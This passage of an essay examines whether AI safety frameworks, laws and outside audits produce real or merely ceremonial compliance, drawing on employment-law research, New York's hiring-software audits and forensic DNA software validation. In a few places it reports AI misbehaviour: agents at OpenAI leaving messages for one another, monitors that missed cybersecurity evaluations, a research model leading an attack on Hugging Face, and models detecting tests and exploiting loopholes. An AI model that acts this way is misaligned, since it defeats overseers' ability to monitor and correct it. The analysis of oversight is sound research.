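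Outsiders cannot easily check an announced delay, because they do not know when Anthropic would otherwise have started the run or whether the new security systems would have been ready by then. In September Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, which could in principle let them find out. It has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi says the developers have not given them everything the promise implied, partly to protect their intellectual property.

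### Targets that replaced the promises

Along with version 3.0, Anthropic adopted a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. A goal is weaker than a promise to stop, because the company can miss it and carry on, but it is much easier to check. Anthropic keeps a public archive of the goals it has completed or changed.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one success. In February the company set out to build a method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared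 the goal complete on 6 October.

This commitment appears to have guided Anthropic's work. It was specific and had a deadline, and Anthropic had said beforehand how it would judge the result. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and it had to give up little that it wanted to keep, since better filters help it sell its models.

The next goal of this kind relates to the promise Anthropic removed in February. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the roadmap of 19 October includes a plan for a policy on how fast AI development should go. The policy is due in the same month as the delayed training run. If Anthropic states which findings would delay a run, and for how long, it will have restored part of that promise, and outsiders will be able to see whether it starts the run before or after making the commitment.

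## Whether legal duties and outside audits close the gap

In February 2026, Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. A law or an outside auditor might be able to. On the hopeful view, managers who know that an outsider will compare the paperwork with the work have a good reason to make them match. Power's two failures of audit suggest instead that the company may produce paperwork that auditors can check while the work stays the same or gets worse.

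Both views predict tidier documents, so finding them wouldn't show which view is right. Better evidence would be whether anyone did the work differently, and what happened when a check had a bad result. AI developers have had legal duties of this kind only since 2025, but American employers have had similar ones for much longer.

### How employers shaped the law against discrimination

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race or sex, but Congress did not define discrimination or list what an employer must do to avoid it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 organizations for *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and argued that employers responded to the vague law with visible signs of good faith, such as an equal opportunity office and written rules. She called these symbolic structures because they demonstrate attention to the law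 whether or not they affect hiring or pay.

So far this is Meyer and Rowan's argument with a statute in place of public opinion. Edelman went further by examining how courts treat the structures. A judge in a discrimination case has to decide what a fair employer does, and she naturally looks at what respectable employers do. Once most of them have a grievance procedure, having one begins to look like obeying the law. The employers' own answer to the vague statute then becomes part of what the statute means, a process Edelman called legal endogeneity.

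In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger described how personnel specialists promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits, and how courts later gave employers some of that protection. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against certain harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help they offered. A worker who doesn't use a grievance procedure because she expects her manager to punish her for complaining may therefore lose her case.

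Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred fair treatment from a structure's existence without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period and was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the employer that she could not observe directly.

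Court opinions leave out the many disputes that settle, so they can't show how the law works for most employees. A structure that begins as a symbol can also do some good, as Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found for workplaces that made somebody responsible for diversity. Edelman's argument still holds, because a judge who never examines how a procedure works in practice can't tell whether it is empty. A regulator reading an AI developer's safety framework has much the same problem, since nobody can directly observe whether a model is safe.

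### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city agency that enforces it, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

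The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants advance to the next round, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it. The city was relying on job seekers to avoid biased tools and on employers' reluctance to publish low ratios.

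For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the results in late 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

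Only 11 employers had posted both. The students looked at firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently. They also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview therefore has no duty to audit the tool, even if another firm using the same software does. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or was never subject to it. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied,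 and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

One employer did change its practice by not using its tools for jobs in New York City, though it presumably still used them for applicants elsewhere.

The published results look suspiciously good. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study thought that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a sensible reason to withhold an audit, because the fine for not posting it is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger lawsuit.

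### What the audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had one. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

Some employers posted each new audit at the web address of the old one, which erased the earlier result. The rules also allowed gaps in the audits, the most serious of which was missing information on applicants' race or sex. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women go forward, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and eight of them went forward. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women is 50 out of 140, and the ratio falls to 0.71. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed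 for missing data in this way, they found that the tools could often fail the 0.8 test, so an audit's published figures could be calculated correctly and still mislead.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city agency's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible ones. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the agency. It also had a workbook for judging violations but did not use it.

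National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency had received very few complaints and never checked why. The low number is almost no evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants rejected by software seldom know that software was involved. There would have been nearly as few complaints if most employers had been breaking the law.

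A second outside check exposed failings in the first, which gives the hopeful view some support. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools, which would give inspectors a more direct view of how the tools are used. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's early priorities.

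Law firms' advice to employers also resembles what Edelman described. DLA Piper suggests reviewing existing audits under legal privilege, to find and fix faults before they create liability, and keeping an organized record of everything the employer has done to comply. WilmerHale suggests deciding in advance who will answer the agency and how to gather the documents. This is reasonable advice to a client, but an employer could follow most of it without changing whom it hires, though one that found a biased tool during the review might replace it.

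Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation in Illinois, so employers there are responsible for the result as well as the paperwork. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but replaces the audit with notices. Using an automated tool will be no defence to a discrimination claim there, but those deciding the claim may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Their decisions will provide a new test of Edelman's theory by showing whether they ask what the testing could have found or accept it simply because it took place.

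### A standard that laboratories can meet without setting limits

Vagueness can also defeat an audit when nobody disputes that the rules apply. American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture from a crime scene. The developers of one such program, STRmix, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases. Before using such a program, a laboratory has to test it on samples from known contributors to find out which kinds of sample it handles reliably, so that analysts don't use it on the others.

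The ASB 018 standard, published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared it with five laboratory reports on STRmix, two of them from the same New York laboratory. They concluded that all five reports could count as meeting the standard but fell short of what its drafters had wanted.

One failure of the laboratories' reports on STRmix is that they describe the program under ideal use, while courts use them to judge evidence that ordinary analysts produce. An analyst must tell STRmix how many people contributed to the sample, which is often difficult, and a wrong number can spoil the result. In one New York test, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Two other laboratories avoided the difficulty by giving the program the correct number, which no analyst would know in a real case.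 The New York laboratory also wrote that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but it did not test whether analysts do.

More seriously, none of the five reports used the errors it found to set limits on when the laboratory may use the program, although finding such limits is the main point of the exercise. Jin and colleagues trace this to the wording of the standard, which lets laboratories "address" or "consider" a subject with little or no testing. The standard also treats the analyst's choices and the program's accuracy as separate items, so a laboratory can address each without ever testing the two together.

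Judges have responded in both of the ways that Edelman's work suggests looking for. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the program's results. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratories' own tests had established. Those judges had a definite limit to enforce. A defendant's lawyer has much less basis for challenging a report that states no such limit, so a laboratory that wants its evidence admitted may be better off leaving the limit vague.

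Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, and a strict inspector might have failed some of these reports. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only one laboratory claimed to comply with it. The sample is also small, since 91 American laboratories use STRmix. But Jin and colleagues wanted to know what the standard allows, and a few examples are enough to show that.

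### What the law requires of AI developers

A law can require a developer to publish a document, justify a decision, give someone access or achieve an outcome. Publishing a document is the easiest of these requirements to meet and to check.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires documents. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed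 that requirement before passing it.

The duty to follow the framework turns a voluntary promise into one that the state's attorney general can enforce, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This is a form of recoupling, since developers now have a legal reason to do what their documents say. But they still write the commitments themselves, so the law also encourages them to make fewer. The fine is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a public finding that one had broken its own safety rules would presumably hurt more.

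SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This should deter lying, but a developer can comply ceremonially without making any false statements. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, which should discourage silent revision. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, made after the law took effect, still left two thirds of the material changes unannounced or only partly announced. But the law may not have covered that policy, because Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance.

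The European Union asks for more justification. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one accepted way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that signs must send regulators a report on each such model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what circumstances would undermine that conclusion. The planners Clarke studied never had to identify such circumstances, and under a similar rule Alyeska would have had to state that its spill plan depended on calm seas.

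The code also requires developers to give independent outsiders access to evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code comes closest to requiring an outcome, because a developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, but the developer sets the criteria for that judgement. Regulators can challenge the judgement, though the strength of this check depends largely on whether they have enough staff. They could easily come to treat a complete report as proof of a safe model, as the judges Edelman studied did with grievance procedures.

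New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that first passed the legislature would have regulated an outcome, by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Like that law, the act now mainly requires documents, namely a published framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.

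Illinois will also require audits, starting in 2028. This goes further than requiring publication, because auditors need access. But if an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with an undemanding framework will pass easily. Experience with Local Law 144 also suggests that lawmakers should decide early which developers must be audited and what happens to those that get a bad report.

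The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers some of the same ground without any legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding. It promises access for an auditor, but nobody can sue a company that provides very little access.

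None of these rules sets a maximum level of risk, and that is defensible. Illinois can hold employers responsible for hiring outcomes because thousands of decisions produce figures that anyone can compare. If a government set a yearly limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe, it would have no such figures, and developers' estimates would be guesses.

### What an auditor would see

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. The paper covers only compliance reviews and sketches three versions that a developer could adopt.

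| Version | What the reviewer sees | What the public learns | If the developer is not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Published documents and organization charts | That a review took place | It delays nothing |
| More ambitious | Also internal reports, system documentation and interviews with staff | The overall result | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas |
| Comprehensive | Also how staff carry out procedures, and technical systems such as monitoring and code | A summary report | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |

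The minimalist version is likely to produce ceremonial compliance. An accounting firm compares one set of documents with another, the company announces that the review happened, and no finding can affect a release. The paper presents it as a cheap way to begin. A company that starts there might go further, but it might also stop because it has already earned most of the legitimacy a fuller review would bring.

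OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in shows how greater access could help a reviewer find more problems. A minimalist reviewer in June 2026 would have seen a published framework. A more ambitious reviewer might have been led by interviews to the team that had noticed agents leaving messages for one another in May. A reviewer with access to technical systems could have discovered that the monitors did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations. But OpenAI might still have passed, because its framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. An adequacy review is meant to find that kind of weakness.

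Some evidence supports the hopeful view. The paper cites research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and cases in which they told reviewers about problems they had not mentioned to senior managers. Such disclosures would help against structural secrecy, because a reviewer can pass information between departments that don't talk to each other. But giving reviewers deeper access also creates a security risk. By one count, 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 involved outside parties, and a thief who obtained a leading model's weights could do a great deal of harm.

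*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranked by how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's claims and examines the company as a whole, including models that only the staff use. An audit at this level would cover the kind of research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. At the fourth and highest level, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

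The paper recommends the first level for leading developers in general and the second, soon, for the most advanced. It admits that nobody yet knows how to carry out the third or fourth. The grades are useful because they discourage readers from mistaking a modest check for a thorough one. The paper also wants conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, so that a company could not keep citing an audit of a model it has since retrained. It also proposes a body to audit the auditors. Power would recognize this remedy, but the Comptroller's review in New York suggests that it can work, at least if the second examiner is more thorough than the first.

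Grading an auditor's access leaves open which question the auditor addresses. The forensic laboratories had complete access to their own software and analysts, but their reports set no limits.

### How much outside checking exists

No one today achieves more than the first assurance level, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most outside assessments of AI developers use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When a developer lets assessors see more, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish. Assessors who want another contract also have a reason to soften their criticism.

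The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, says that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to write some practices into law. It also finds that reliable pre-release testing has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An outside evaluator who reruns the developer's tests has the same problem. Even if the evaluator has no stake in a good result, a model could still pass by behaving well only during tests.

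Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious attempt so far to give outsiders a closer view. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in people from other organizations and giving them access like that of its employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Someone who works inside a company for months can watch a decision being made, read the objections and notice which ones are left out of the published version. That evidence would help a good deal in telling a ceremonial assessment from a real one.

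Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, though thezvi says it has not done so on all the terms the pledge implied. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during their pilot review, which suggests what closer access might achieve. But the pledges are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes what its evaluators find can end the arrangement.
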